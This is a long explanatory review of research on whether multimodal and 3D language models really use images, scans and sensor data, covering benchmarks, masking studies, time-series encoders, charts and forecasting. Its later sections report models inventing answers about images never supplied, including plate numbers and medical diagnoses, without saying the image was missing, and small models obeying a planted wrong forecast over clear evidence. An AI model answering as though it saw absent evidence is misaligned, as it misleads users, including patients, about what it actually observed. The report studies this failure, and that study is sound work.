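VRS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4

This score equals the average accuracy, so it doesn't reward consistency as intended. A group with c correct answers counts toward the first c percentages, so it contributes c/4 to the score, which is also the fraction of its questions the model got right.

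For example, suppose 80% of groups have at least one correct answer, 50% have at least two, 20% have at least three and 10% have all four. The score is the average of these percentages, 160/4 = 40. It equals the percentage of all answers that are correct: 30% of groups have exactly one correct answer, 30% have two, 10% have three and 10% have four, which averages 1.6 out of 4, or 40%. A model with all four right in 40% of groups and none right in the rest would also score 40, even though it is perfectly consistent.

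The percentage of groups with all four correct is therefore the better measure of consistency when compared with the average. GPT4Scene answered 18.2% of the rotated questions correctly. If it were perfectly consistent, it would get all four right in 18.2% of groups. If its answers within a group were unrelated, it would get all four right in 0.1% of groups, at least two right in 15.4% and at least one right in 55.2%. The actual figures were 0.5%, 14.3% and 55.5%, so getting one direction right hardly made it more likely to get another right.

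One likely reason is that the models don't use the direction the observer is facing. Such a model would give the same answer to all four versions and usually get at most one right. When Ma and colleagues removed the description of the observer's position and direction from SQA3D, LEO's score fell only from 52.2% to 51.7%, although working out what is on someone's right requires knowing which way that person is facing.

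### Training that discourages guessing

Ma and colleagues tried to fix this by giving more weight to answers that the blind model finds hard to guess. The weight on each token of the correct answer is

w = log p_blind / log p

where p_blind is the probability the blind model gives the token and p is the probability from the model in training. Suppose the model in training gives both "TV" and "whiteboard" a probability of 0.5 in the rooms where they are correct. If the blind model gives "TV" 0.9, its weight is 0.15. If the blind model gives "whiteboard" 0.05, its weight is 4.3, so this example affects training far more. The weight has to stay fixed during each update. Otherwise, multiplying it by log p would leave only log p_blind, which training can't change.

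On the filtered questions, this raised LEO from 19.1% to 29.3% and Chat-Scene from 22.1% to 33.9%. On all of SQA3D, LEO fell to 48.2% and Chat-Scene to 48.9%. The blind version had correctly answered 413 of the 591 questions that Chat-Scene newly got wrong, so Ma and colleagues argue that most of the correct answers it lost had been lucky guesses.

That is plausible, but selection affects this comparison too. The filter had removed many of the questions that the normally trained models answered correctly. A retrained model that got a different set of questions right would therefore score higher on the filtered test even if it used the scene no better. A second run of ordinary training would show how large this effect is.

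The method did less well in an independent test. In *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied it to another 3D model, SceneCOT. On questions with an ambiguous reference, missing evidence or a false premise, the model scored 68.4% with the method and 68.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. On normal questions, it scored 71.2% with the method and 79.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. They had to reimplement the method because the complete official training code wasn't available, which may partly explain the poor results.

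### Masking each input in turn

Blind training measures how well a model could do without the scene. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Point, the Vision and the Text*, measured what finished models depend on by masking their inputs, in a study first posted in April 2025. They masked the point coordinates, then the images or point colors, then both. They also tried a written description of each object's type, location, size and appearance, both alone and in addition to the normal input. These are the scores on ScanQA in percent:

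| Input | 3D-LLM | LEO | LL3DA | Chat-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 34.5 | 46.8 | 34.4 | 40.3 |
| Coordinates masked | 34.8 | 23.4 | 1.2 | 37.6 |
| Images or colors masked | 28.6 | 33.7 | 33.9 | 25.7 |
| Both masked | 30.5 | 20.8 | 1.2 | 29.4 |
| Written description only | 22.4 | 34.9 | 20.3 | 55.5 |
| Normal plus description | 25.2 | 53.6 | 37.0 | 55.3 |

Coordinates made no difference to 3D-LLM and little to Chat-Scene, both of which use photographs from several angles. LEO and LL3DA, which encode colored points, depended heavily on coordinates. A fifth model, Chat-3D, scored about 10% both with its normal input and with everything masked, so its setup was probably faulty.

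However, a large drop doesn't necessarily show that a model uses 3D data well. LL3DA never trained on masked coordinates, and its 1.2% looks more like a breakdown than a measure of what it can't guess without them. The two methods also give different results for LEO. Its SQA3D score fell to 43.3% when the 3D input was removed after training, but a version trained without 3D input scored 50.6%.

Descriptions helped every model in the table except 3D-LLM. Chat-Scene did much better with the description alone than with its normal input. ScanQA asks many questions about things like the color of a cabinet, which are easy to answer from a description that names the cabinet and its color. So these results don't show that text is better for geometry.

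Zhang and colleagues tested geometry more strictly, with 1,104 groups of four questions about reversible relations. If the lamp is to the left of the sofa, for example, the model should infer that the sofa is to the right of the lamp. GPT4Scene did best, getting all four questions right in 12.2% of groups. LEO scored 11.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 7.3% from video frames and 4.0% from a written description. Answers had to match the expected wording, which favors models trained on similar questions.

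The researchers also masked LEO's tokens for the objects each question was about. Its ScanQA score fell only from 29.5% to 26.5%. Masking the first few object tokens, which received the most attention regardless of what they represented, raised the score to 31.8%. These first tokens resemble the attention sinks that Fan and colleagues found among image tokens.

### The unicorn on the table

An agent can also get a question that it can't answer from the scene. Zhao and colleagues showed three models a room with a table. Two correctly said that there was no unicorn on the table, but when asked what color the unicorn was, all three named a color.

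The UNICORNS benchmark has 3,136 test questions. Half are normal, and half have a problem such as a false premise, two objects that fit the description, or a closed container whose contents the scan can't show. Three language models judge each answer, and an answer fails if it makes even one unsupported claim about the scene. GPT4Scene, the best of six existing 3D models, scored 61.2% on the normal questions and 40.9% on the problematic ones.

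Fine-tuning on 1,650 examples raised SceneCOT's score on the problematic questions from 39.1% to 68.6%. Without the scene, the fine-tuned model scored 32.7%. Part of this gap may again come from giving the model an input it had never trained on, but it is still good evidence that 3D models can learn to rely on the scene when their training examples require it.

Those results assume a scan of the entire room, which an agent entering a new room doesn't have. When Zhao and colleagues kept only what was visible from a single viewpoint and adjusted the correct answers to match, their best model's overall score fell from 77.2% to 55.2%.

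### Floor plans from photographs

Frontier models usually work from ordinary photographs instead of point clouds. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether they can work out an apartment's layout from photographs. An agent gets about 20 photos of the apartment's interior and has to draw a floor plan with the rooms, their relative sizes and the doors between them. It does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes from one to the next.

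A program converts the drawing into a graph of connected rooms and compares it with the real plan. Half the score is the Jaccard similarity of the connections:

J = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

Another 20% depends on how many doors each room has, 10% on how densely the rooms connect, 10% on the number of rooms, and 5% each on the number and orientation of the doors. The result is then rescaled:

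score = (raw − random) / (1 − random)

A perfect plan gets 1, and anything at or below the random baseline gets 0. In the first version of the test, Petersson, Backlund and colleagues (*Blueprint-Bench*, 2025) made this baseline by having models draw typical apartments without photos. This is a kind of blind baseline, so rescaling against it removes most of the credit for guessing that a bathroom is small or that a hallway connects to everything.

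On the October 2026 leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.512, GPT-6 Astra 0.497 and the open-weight Kimi K3 0.295. Scores have risen quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was among the top three when the benchmark came out in May, scored 0.265, and most models in the September 2025 version did no better than the random baseline.

The human score is a rough reference point. It covers only 12 of the 50 apartments, and errors in room size lowered it even when the layout was right. In the first version, every human-drawn plan had the right connections, but some had the rooms in the wrong order of size. The scoring program identified rooms by their size rank, so it also marked correct connections in those plans as wrong.

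An apartment has a bedroom, a kitchen and a hallway, numbered 1 to 3 from largest to smallest, and the hallway connects to both other rooms. The connections are 1–3 and 2–3. If someone draws the hallway slightly larger than the kitchen, the same doors become 1–2 and 2–3. The two plans then share only one of three distinct connections, so J falls from 1 to 0.33. If version 2 still identifies rooms by size rank, an agent that misplaces some doors but ranks sizes better could tie with a human whose doors are all correct.

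The score also ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the apartment gets full marks. A robot following a mirrored floor plan would turn left where it should turn right.

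## How are time series, tables and sensor readings fed to a language model?

Many sensors record how one quantity changes, producing a time series, which is a list of readings at regular intervals. An agent can pass readings from a heart monitor, an electricity meter or a phone's motion sensor to a language model as numbers written in text, a line chart or vectors from an encoder.

### One minute of motion, three ways

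A phone's motion sensor measures acceleration along three axes. At 50 readings a second, it produces 9,000 numbers in a minute (3 × 50 × 60). The number of tokens depends heavily on the route:

| Route | Tokens | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Written numbers, four tokens each | 36,000 | nothing, unless the harness rounds them or cuts the series short |
| Line charts | 230 to 690 | small differences and very fast changes |
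| Encoder, 50 readings per token | 180 | whatever training did not reward the encoder for keeping |

The model in *Twice Upon a Time* (Zisling, Nochumsohn and colleagues, 2026) uses 230 tokens per chart. At that rate, one chart with a line for each of the three axes would take 230 tokens, and three separate charts would take 690.

A chart can't show more detail than its pixels allow. If it is 700 pixels wide, each column of pixels shows about four readings, so fast shaking turns into a solid band. If it is 300 pixels high and covers a range of 40 meters per second squared, each pixel covers about 0.13 meters per second squared, and smaller differences disappear.

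Encoders have a less obvious problem. Sensors have very different scales, so most encoders first normalize a series by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

x′ = (x − μ) / σ

The accelerometer in a phone lying flat on a table reads about 9.8 m/s² on its vertical axis because of gravity, with noise of perhaps 0.02 m/s². Shaking the phone produces swings hundreds of times as large as that noise. After each series is normalized to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the still phone may look much like the shaken one. Designers can avoid this by also giving the model each series' original mean and standard deviation.

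### Why written numbers are hard to read

Four tokens per reading is a low estimate. *TsLLM* (Parker, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of four to eight, including separators. One of the paper's heart recordings has 12 channels, each with 100 readings a second for ten seconds. Written as text, those 12,000 readings take 84,000 tokens, or seven each. The paper's encoder turns 32 readings into one token, so the same recording needs fewer than 400.

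Splitting a number into tokens also obscures its size. A tokenizer that groups up to three digits from the left keeps 999 whole but splits 1000 into "100" and "0". As a result, 1000 starts with the same token as 100, even though it is only one more than 999. Decimals cause a similar problem. The tokens after the point in 9.8 and 9.75 may be "8" and "75", so the smaller number has the larger token. Models can learn to handle these cases, but only from examples, and Parker and colleagues found little high-quality time-series data in the text that language models train on.

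Trends are hard to find in a long list of readings. If the phone slowly tilts and its vertical reading falls from 9.8 to 9.4 over the minute, the average change between consecutive readings is about 0.00013, while the noise is 150 times as large. Comparing neighboring readings doesn't reveal the trend, so the model has to compare averages over thousands of tokens. A chart scaled to the data would show the trend as a sloping line.

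Peaks in a rhythmic signal end up far apart in the text, as do values from the same column of a flattened grid. Someone walking at two steps a second produces a peak every 25 readings. If the harness writes the three axes together, each instant takes 12 tokens and the peaks are about 300 tokens apart.

### Encoders for time series

A time-series encoder cuts the series into patches, like an image encoder, but each patch is a run of consecutive readings. A small network f turns the P readings of a patch into one vector of the language model's width:

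h = f(x₁, …, x_P)

ChatTS, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2024, connects such a network to Qwen2.5-14B. It normalizes each series and supplies the original scale separately. To align the vectors with text, ChatTS was trained on series paired with written descriptions and questions. A program generated these series with known trends, cycles and spikes, because few real recordings come with a good description.

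Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *TimeSense*, argue that training on text answers alone lets a model neglect the series. Most of the loss comes from ordinary words, and when their model produced words about the series, it mostly attended to the instructions. They made two changes. First, they put each reading's position in the series next to its value, because a patch otherwise doesn't record where its readings came from. Second, they added a small network that has to rebuild the original series X from the language model's final vectors. If X̂ is the rebuilt series and F is the Fourier transform, which splits a series into waves of different frequencies, the total loss is

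L = L_text + ‖X̂ − X‖² + ‖F(X̂) − F(X)‖²

As written, the third term can't serve its purpose, which is to make the model keep rapid changes that the second term neglects. By Parseval's theorem, the squared difference between two complete Fourier transforms is n times the squared difference between the series themselves, where n is the number of readings. For a series of 256 readings, adding the third term therefore has the same effect as multiplying the second by 257. Removing the Fourier term or the rebuilding network lowered scores on splitting a series into trends by up to 15%. If the training code follows the formula, the benefit of the Fourier term came from giving reconstruction more weight.

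Accurate reconstruction also shows only that the information is still present at the end of the network. The model might not use it when answering.

These are some of the scores, from 0 to 1, on Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, EvalTS. GPT-5 and Qwen2.5 received the series as text.

| Task | TimeSense 14B | GPT-5 | ChatTS 14B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trend of one series | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
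| Points where one series changes | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Splitting a series into trends | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Finding anomalies by a stated rule | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Ranking anomalies and finding the cause | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.01 |

TimeSense was trained on series from the same generator that produced the test, so the first table overstates its lead. On one outside dataset with patterns missing from its training data, the 14B version scored 0.67 to 0.72, depending on series length, and the 7B version scored 0.32 at best. GPT-5 scored 0.32 to 0.50, and ChatTime, which was trained on similar data, scored 0.75 to 0.90. The larger TimeSense model learned something general, but much less than the first table suggests.

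ChatTS and TimeSense start from a language model that was already trained. In *Chronicle*, Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small network of 324 million parameters on text and time series from the beginning. Each time-series token covers 32 readings and combines four lists of 32 numbers: the position in the series, the normalized values, a marker for missing readings, and the channel. An inverse hyperbolic sine then keeps extreme values from dominating, so a spike 100 standard deviations high becomes about 5.3. Text and time series pass through the same layers, and only the input and output parts differ.

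About 92% of Chronicle's training batches were text. On 19 language tests, the final version averaged 40.6%, the same as Google's Gemma 3 270M, which had trained on about 40 times as much text. Given these scores, it's unlikely that training on time series badly damages a model's language skills, but the comparison models differ in data and design, so we can't tell from them whether the series helped. Quinlan and colleagues also report that Chronicle forecast better than every supervised method they tried for combining text with series. It is too small to discuss a sensor reading with a user, but that wasn't its purpose.

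### Numbers, charts and encoders on the same questions

*Language Models Still Struggle to Zero-shot Reason about Time Series* (Merrill et al., 2024) reported that language models had trouble with time series written as text, according to Quinlan and colleagues. Later studies gave the same models charts as well.

Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Consistency to Complementarity*, ran one of the broadest comparisons. Some of their questions ask for a category, such as whether a series is rising, and others ask for a number, such as the size of a spike. These are the scores in percent:

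| Model and input | Real data, category | Real data, number | Synthetic data, category | Synthetic data, number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, numbers | 69.5 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 47.9 |
| GPT-5.2, charts | 82.3 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.2, both | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, numbers | 80.3 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, charts | 86.6 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 56.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, both | 85.2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 57.0 |
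| ChatTS, encoder | 82.4 | 77.0 | 85.3 | 79.5 |
| MADI, encoder and charts | 88.5 | 83.8 | 90.0 | 87.2 |

Charts gave better results than written numbers in every column, even when the answer was a number. Adding the numbers to the charts mostly made results slightly worse. MADI, which Ni and colleagues built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, benefited from having both, but they had trained it to match each patch of readings to the corresponding strip of the chart.

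The two models with encoders had trained on synthetic series like those in the test, which explains much of their lead on synthetic data. On real data, Gemini 3 Pro, when given charts, beat ChatTS on categories but scored 5 points lower on numbers. A small model with an encoder can evidently measure a series more precisely than a much larger model can read it from a chart.

Ni and colleagues also used a set of Merrill's questions about what would differ between two series. Gemini 3 Pro got 68% right from both numbers and charts, while GPT-5.2 got 43% from numbers and 51% from charts. The questions were still hard for the leading models of late 2025, and charts helped only GPT-5.2. On a set of deductive questions, GPT-5.2 scored 0% from numbers and 51% from charts. The zero is more likely to come from answers in a rejected format than from a failure to understand numbers.

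The advantage of charts over text also depends on their resolution. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (2026) tested GPT-4o on heart recordings. The model scored 40.1% with text and 41.6% with an ordinary chart. Halving the chart's resolution reduced the score to 31.0%, so a test using only that chart would have favored text. Doubling the resolution raised the score to 44.2%.

*Rationale-Grounded In-Context Learning for Time Series Reasoning with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on predicting changes in a stock index, road traffic and wind power. Charts raised its F1 score by an average of 13 points. For wind power, however, the model scored about 56 with or without charts on another measure, AUC, where guessing would score 50.

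An agent often has to decide whether a pattern calls for action. In *KairosVL*, Si, Pei and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 real cases in which an operator had to use charts and a written rule to decide whether to change an alert's priority. Each case had two options, and GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 83.3% across three scenarios. Some models failed because they misread the chart, for example by mistaking a 24-hour traffic cycle for a 20-hour one.

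Si and colleagues trained a 7B model to recognize noise, cycles and unusual stretches before training it to reason about rules. In the hardest scenario for the original model, accuracy rose from 45.3% to 73.3%. When they skipped the first stage, the model learned to give short, vague explanations because its detailed ones were often wrong.

Zisling and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of charts and normalization by drawing every series twice. The first picture is an ordinary line chart that shows the scale. For the second, they cut the series into overlapping windows and place these side by side as the columns of an image, so a repeating cycle appears as stripes. They then rescale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1. Multiplying the series by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change this second picture, so the model can recognize a cycle whatever its size.

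The second picture adds 64 tokens. It raised accuracy on TSRBench, a broad test of reasoning about time series, by about 8 points to 53.2%. This is close to the 55.6% that GPT-5 scored with text and charts. Scores improved for reasoning, prediction and decisions but barely changed for perceiving a series.

### Does a language model help with forecasting?

Forecasting means predicting the next values of a series, and researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether language models contribute anything to it. Many forecasting systems that use a language model have an encoder that turns the series into vectors, a language model that processes them, and a decoder that turns the result into numbers. In 2024, Tan and colleagues removed the language model from several such systems and found that the forecasts stayed about as good or improved. This was a serious objection to including the language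 model, since it requires by far the most computation.

Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, replied that the earlier tests were too small. They trained on 55 datasets together and compared three versions of each system: one with a pretrained GPT-2, one with a GPT-2 with random weights, and one with no language model. In the design that kept GPT-2 frozen, the pretrained version had the lowest error on 6 of 10 datasets from the training collection and on 6 of 7 new ones.

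The effect varied widely between datasets. On NASDAQ stock data, which was new to the system, the pretrained model reduced the squared error from 1.85 to 0.74, but on road traffic data it raised the error from 0.38 to 0.40. Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining helped most when a series changed its behavior over time, and that the encoder and decoder alone were often enough for a stable series.

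Some of their evidence is weak. In the frozen design, the pretrained GPT-2 beat one with random weights on all 17 datasets, but a frozen random network mostly scrambles its input, and this one did worse than using no language model. The language model also received a written description and summary statistics for each dataset. Removing the model presumably removed these too, so part of the gain from including it may come from the extra information. Replacing GPT-2 with the much stronger Qwen3 didn't consistently help.

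*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed and recommends a comparison that changes only the language model and keeps the datasets, preprocessing and tuning budget fixed. That recommendation seems right. Until someone runs the comparison, the best reading is that pretraining on text helps with unfamiliar or shifting data and wastes computation on much else.

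Whether a current model can forecast by reading the numbers as text is a separate matter, and here the recent results are surprisingly good. Ashok, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf-Bench*, used simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. A task shows how one quantity responded when up to five conditions changed, then gives the future conditions and asks for the response. The score compares a model with a naive forecast that repeats the last value:

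skill = 1 − (model's error / naive error)

In October 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70%, both reading text. The best specialized forecasting models scored 61% to 65%, and XGBoost, a standard statistical method, scored 43%. The longest histories have about 8,000 time steps. With all five conditions included, a history of that length contains 48,000 numbers, or nearly 200,000 tokens at four tokens per number. Language models can therefore now make good forecasts even from a long series written as text.

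All the models did much worse when future conditions were outside the range in the history. Skill was 48% to 85% when a past event repeated and −7% to 50% when the conditions were new. A negative score means that repeating the last value would have been better. In these simulations, each condition always pushes the result in one direction, so real systems could be harder to forecast.

Text is still a poor choice for a small model that has to process many series with little compute. In *Beyond Tokenization* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter model with an encoder had 4% less squared error than DeepSeek-V3.2 on forecasting and about a quarter of its error on filling gaps. The comparison includes only cases where both models gave usable answers, and DeepSeek gave usable answers more often. The small model was trained for these tasks, while DeepSeek had only a prompt, so the encoder may not explain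 the whole difference.

### Tables and graphs

Writing a table as text flattens it into a single sequence, as it does a grid. Suppose a log has 1,000 hourly rows of 10 cells, with four tokens per cell. If the harness writes it row by row, the temperature and humidity for one hour are close together, but the next hour's temperature is 40 tokens away. To find the highest temperature, the model has to compare 1,000 cells spread over 40,000 tokens. Writing the table column by column makes this comparison easier but separates the values for each hour.

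Writing the column name beside every value can help because the model doesn't have to count cells, though it makes the text longer. *LLaTiSA* (2026) tested a similar idea by writing each reading's position next to its value. This raised the score on one task from 57.2 to 85.2 when the input also included a chart.

A picture of a table keeps the rows and columns in place, which made a large difference in Lo and colleagues' matrix experiment. It also keeps merged headings and colored cells, which plain text usually drops. But a picture can fit only so many legible rows, and a picture of numbers shows trends poorly. On three time-series tasks in *LLaTiSA*, scores were 68.0, 97.5 and 62.0 with charts, and 32.4, 75.0 and 32.0 with pictures of the same values in a grid.

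Graphs, in the sense of nodes joined by edges, are even harder to write in a line. A computer network might appear as one edge per line:

```
A - C
D - F
C - D
```

To find the route from A to F, the model has to use the first line, then the third, then the second. In a list of 200 edges, those that belong to one node may be scattered throughout. Grouping the edges by node fixes this but repeats every edge. A full grid of connections for 100 nodes has 10,000 entries, nearly all zeros, and Wen and colleagues found that models lose track of position in this kind of repetitive text. A drawing makes the short route easy to see, unless the graph is so large that lines cross everywhere.

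An agent that can run code can read a file's column names and a few rows, write a program and receive only the result, so the whole file doesn't need to go into the model's input. This works best when the question has an exact definition and the file is large. *TimeThink* (Regmi, Pillai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the first half of a series is higher on average than the second. A program can answer this by computing two averages and comparing them, whether the series has a hundred readings or a million.

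Code is less useful when nobody has defined the pattern to look for. A program that returns the average heart rate won't show that one beat has an odd shape, because it returns only what it was written to calculate. Looking at a chart first can suggest what to calculate.

Choosing the right calculation is also hard with business data. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on company data workflows. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with an average of 82 model calls per task, while Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 197 and Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 250. More than half of what Muse Spark spent on database queries went to tasks where it scored below 5 out of 100.

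### When text and numbers disagree

An agent often gets a written report along with the readings, and the two can conflict. For example, a nurse's note may describe a patient as stable while the monitor shows a decline. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models follow the text or the numbers in such cases.

The test data were generated risk levels that drift up or down with some noise, and the question was whether the next value would be above or below 0.5. Each model received 16 readings as text and a written summary without numbers. When the two sources conflicted, one pointed to the right answer and the other to the wrong one. The models were Qwen3 in four sizes, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and all were very accurate when given only the correct source.

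Nothing in the prompt indicated which source was better, so the models' choices were preferences rather than mistakes. Qwen3 models favored the numbers, Llama and Mistral leaned toward the text, and Gemma was the most balanced. Nearly all the models also gave more weight to whichever source came last.

Carletti and colleagues then gave the models reasons to prefer one source over the other. When the two sources covered different periods and had time stamps, the models usually relied on the newer one, as they should. They were worse at discounting a source with obvious defects, such as a series missing half its values or a summary with a note that the underlying observations were corrupted.

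The largest failures occurred when the prompt included a prediction that contradicted the observations and was described as coming from a forecasting tool that had analyzed them. In many of the tests where the observations came first, Qwen3 and Gemma followed this prediction almost every time, so their accuracy fell close to zero. Llama and Mistral followed it much less often.

The forecast was always wrong by design, whereas in practice a good forecasting tool deserves some trust. But the observations in this experiment were enough for a nearly perfect answer on their own, so the models followed an unsupported prediction over good evidence. The models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, and current frontier models may do better. Putting the observations after the forecast helped considerably, and a harness can do that just by reordering the input. The same tendency to favor the last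 item would hurt an agent whose harness adds an old maintenance report after the latest sensor readings.

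## Does a multimodal model use the image it is given?

A model can answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. It can infer the answer from the question's wording, as was possible for many of the questions about 3D rooms, or it can guess. *NepOOC-M* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model has to decide whether a caption misrepresents a photo. A model that received both the photo and the caption had an F1 score of about 94.6%, and so did one that received only the caption. When the researchers replaced the first model's photos with black images, or swapped photos between examples, at most 1 of its 228 predictions changed.

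That test is convincing because it changes the image while keeping the model the same. Most studies only remove the image, which shows whether a question can be answered without it but not whether the model uses the image when given one.

### Descriptions of images that weren't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested leading models from late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what number a license plate shows, and sent them without any image. On average, the models answered over 60% of the time without mentioning that the image was missing or expressing doubt.

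Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas plate number and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked about a tissue slide that didn't exist, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of such answers to 90–100% for most models.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing any images. The model often answered "normal", but more of its answers named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the mistake easier to understand. But an agent could run into the same problem whenever an upload fails, because a harness that counts attachments automatically could produce the same prompt.

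### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images, using the same prompts. They call the ratio of the two scores the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks near the top.

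A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without images and 75% with them has a mirage score of 60/75 = 0.8. If each question has four options, random guessing would get 25%, so both scores include some luck. Subtracting 25 points from each score gives (60 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.7.

The correction is often larger than that. The table applies it to three of the benchmarks, using Asadi and colleagues' counts of correct answers. MMMU-Pro has four options per question, and the two medical and biological benchmarks have five.

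| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without (%) | Ratio | Ratio after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
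| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images and the lowest without them on all three benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. For that to be true, every ratio of accuracy without images to accuracy with them must be above 0.5, but two of Gemini 3 Pro's ratios are below it. A ratio above 0.5 is also easy to reach on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions such as VQA-RAD, where coin flips would produce a ratio of at least 0.5.

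A high ratio is good evidence that a benchmark score is a poor measure of vision, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the images it was given. If the wording of a question hints at pneumonia, a model can get the answer from the hint, the X-ray or both, and the score is the same. In the example with 60% and 75%, the image changed the result on at least 15 of every 100 questions. It could have changed as many as 65, if 40 wrong answers became right and 25 right answers became wrong. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

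### A chest X-ray model without X-rays

Asadi and colleagues also fine-tuned a text-only model, Qwen2.5 3B, on 100,000 training questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On the held-out test questions, the model beat all the frontier multimodal models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This model can't diagnose anyone. It had learned patterns in how the benchmark words its questions and answers, which the radiologists had no chance to study. The result shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't prove that a model can read an X-ray, though it doesn't establish whether the frontier models used the X-rays they were given.

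In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess. It scored lower than when it wasn't told the image was missing, both on all three benchmarks tested and in 23 of 30 subjects on MMMU-Pro. The team suggests that a model answering as if it had an image can exploit hidden patterns in a benchmark that it doesn't use when asked to guess. However, the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason, so the two conditions differed in more than one way. Whatever the cause, researchers who look for text-answerable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

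To clean up the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 23% to 26% of the questions. The share removed overstates how many questions were answerable from text, because three models guessing independently among four options would remove 58% by luck (1 − 0.75³). As with the filtered 3D questions, this filtering also lowers scores by itself. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is worse than random guessing.

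### School problems that models declined to answer

Croteau and Heffernan got nearly the opposite result in *Seeing Is Solving*. They chose 376 middle-school mathematics problems that can't be solved without the figure, and gave each one to six models three times with the figure and three times without.

Without the figure, the models declined to answer in 95.4% to 98.9% of runs and answered correctly in 0.9% to 2.7%. The best model, o4-mini, gave 650 correct answers with figures and 30 without, so its mirage score would be about 0.05.

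One problem asks for the length of a wire bent around an 8-by-10-inch picture frame. In the figure, the wire forms a row of semicircular bumps, which makes it 62.8 inches long. Without the figure, o3 treated the wire as a plain rectangle in one run and answered 36 inches. Grok 4 gave no length and replied with a request for the figure or a description of the wire's path.

### Why the two studies disagree

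The prompts were very different. In most of the benchmark tests by Asadi and colleagues, the prompt said "You MUST select exactly one answer". Croteau and Heffernan had models fill in a form with a field for whether the problem was solvable, and told them to use that field and list what was missing. *PhantomFill* (2026) found a similar effect in tasks without images. When the output format required a value that the source didn't contain, the share of invented values rose from 2% to 100%.

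The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the 200 questions about absent images didn't require choosing an option. The task also matters, because a missing length makes a calculation impossible, whereas it is easy to write a plausible description of a chest X-ray without seeing one. Lucky guesses were also rare on the school problems because they had no list of options.

Differences between the models probably matter less than differences between the prompts. Croteau and Heffernan used older models from OpenAI and xAI, but GPT-4.1 appears in both studies. It declined 97.7% of the time on the school problems. Yet when Asadi and colleagues asked it to identify the celestial object in a picture they had not provided, it answered Saturn and mentioned the rings. That is only one example. Running the same questions with both prompts would settle the matter, but nobody has done this.

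Newer models have this problem too. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 multimodal models, including Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,116 laboratory science questions. The researchers had removed or revised questions that could be answered from the text. The models still got 21% right without images, compared with 36% with them, and mentioned the missing evidence in only 9.2% of the text-only runs. They were prompted to answer and weren't invited to decline.

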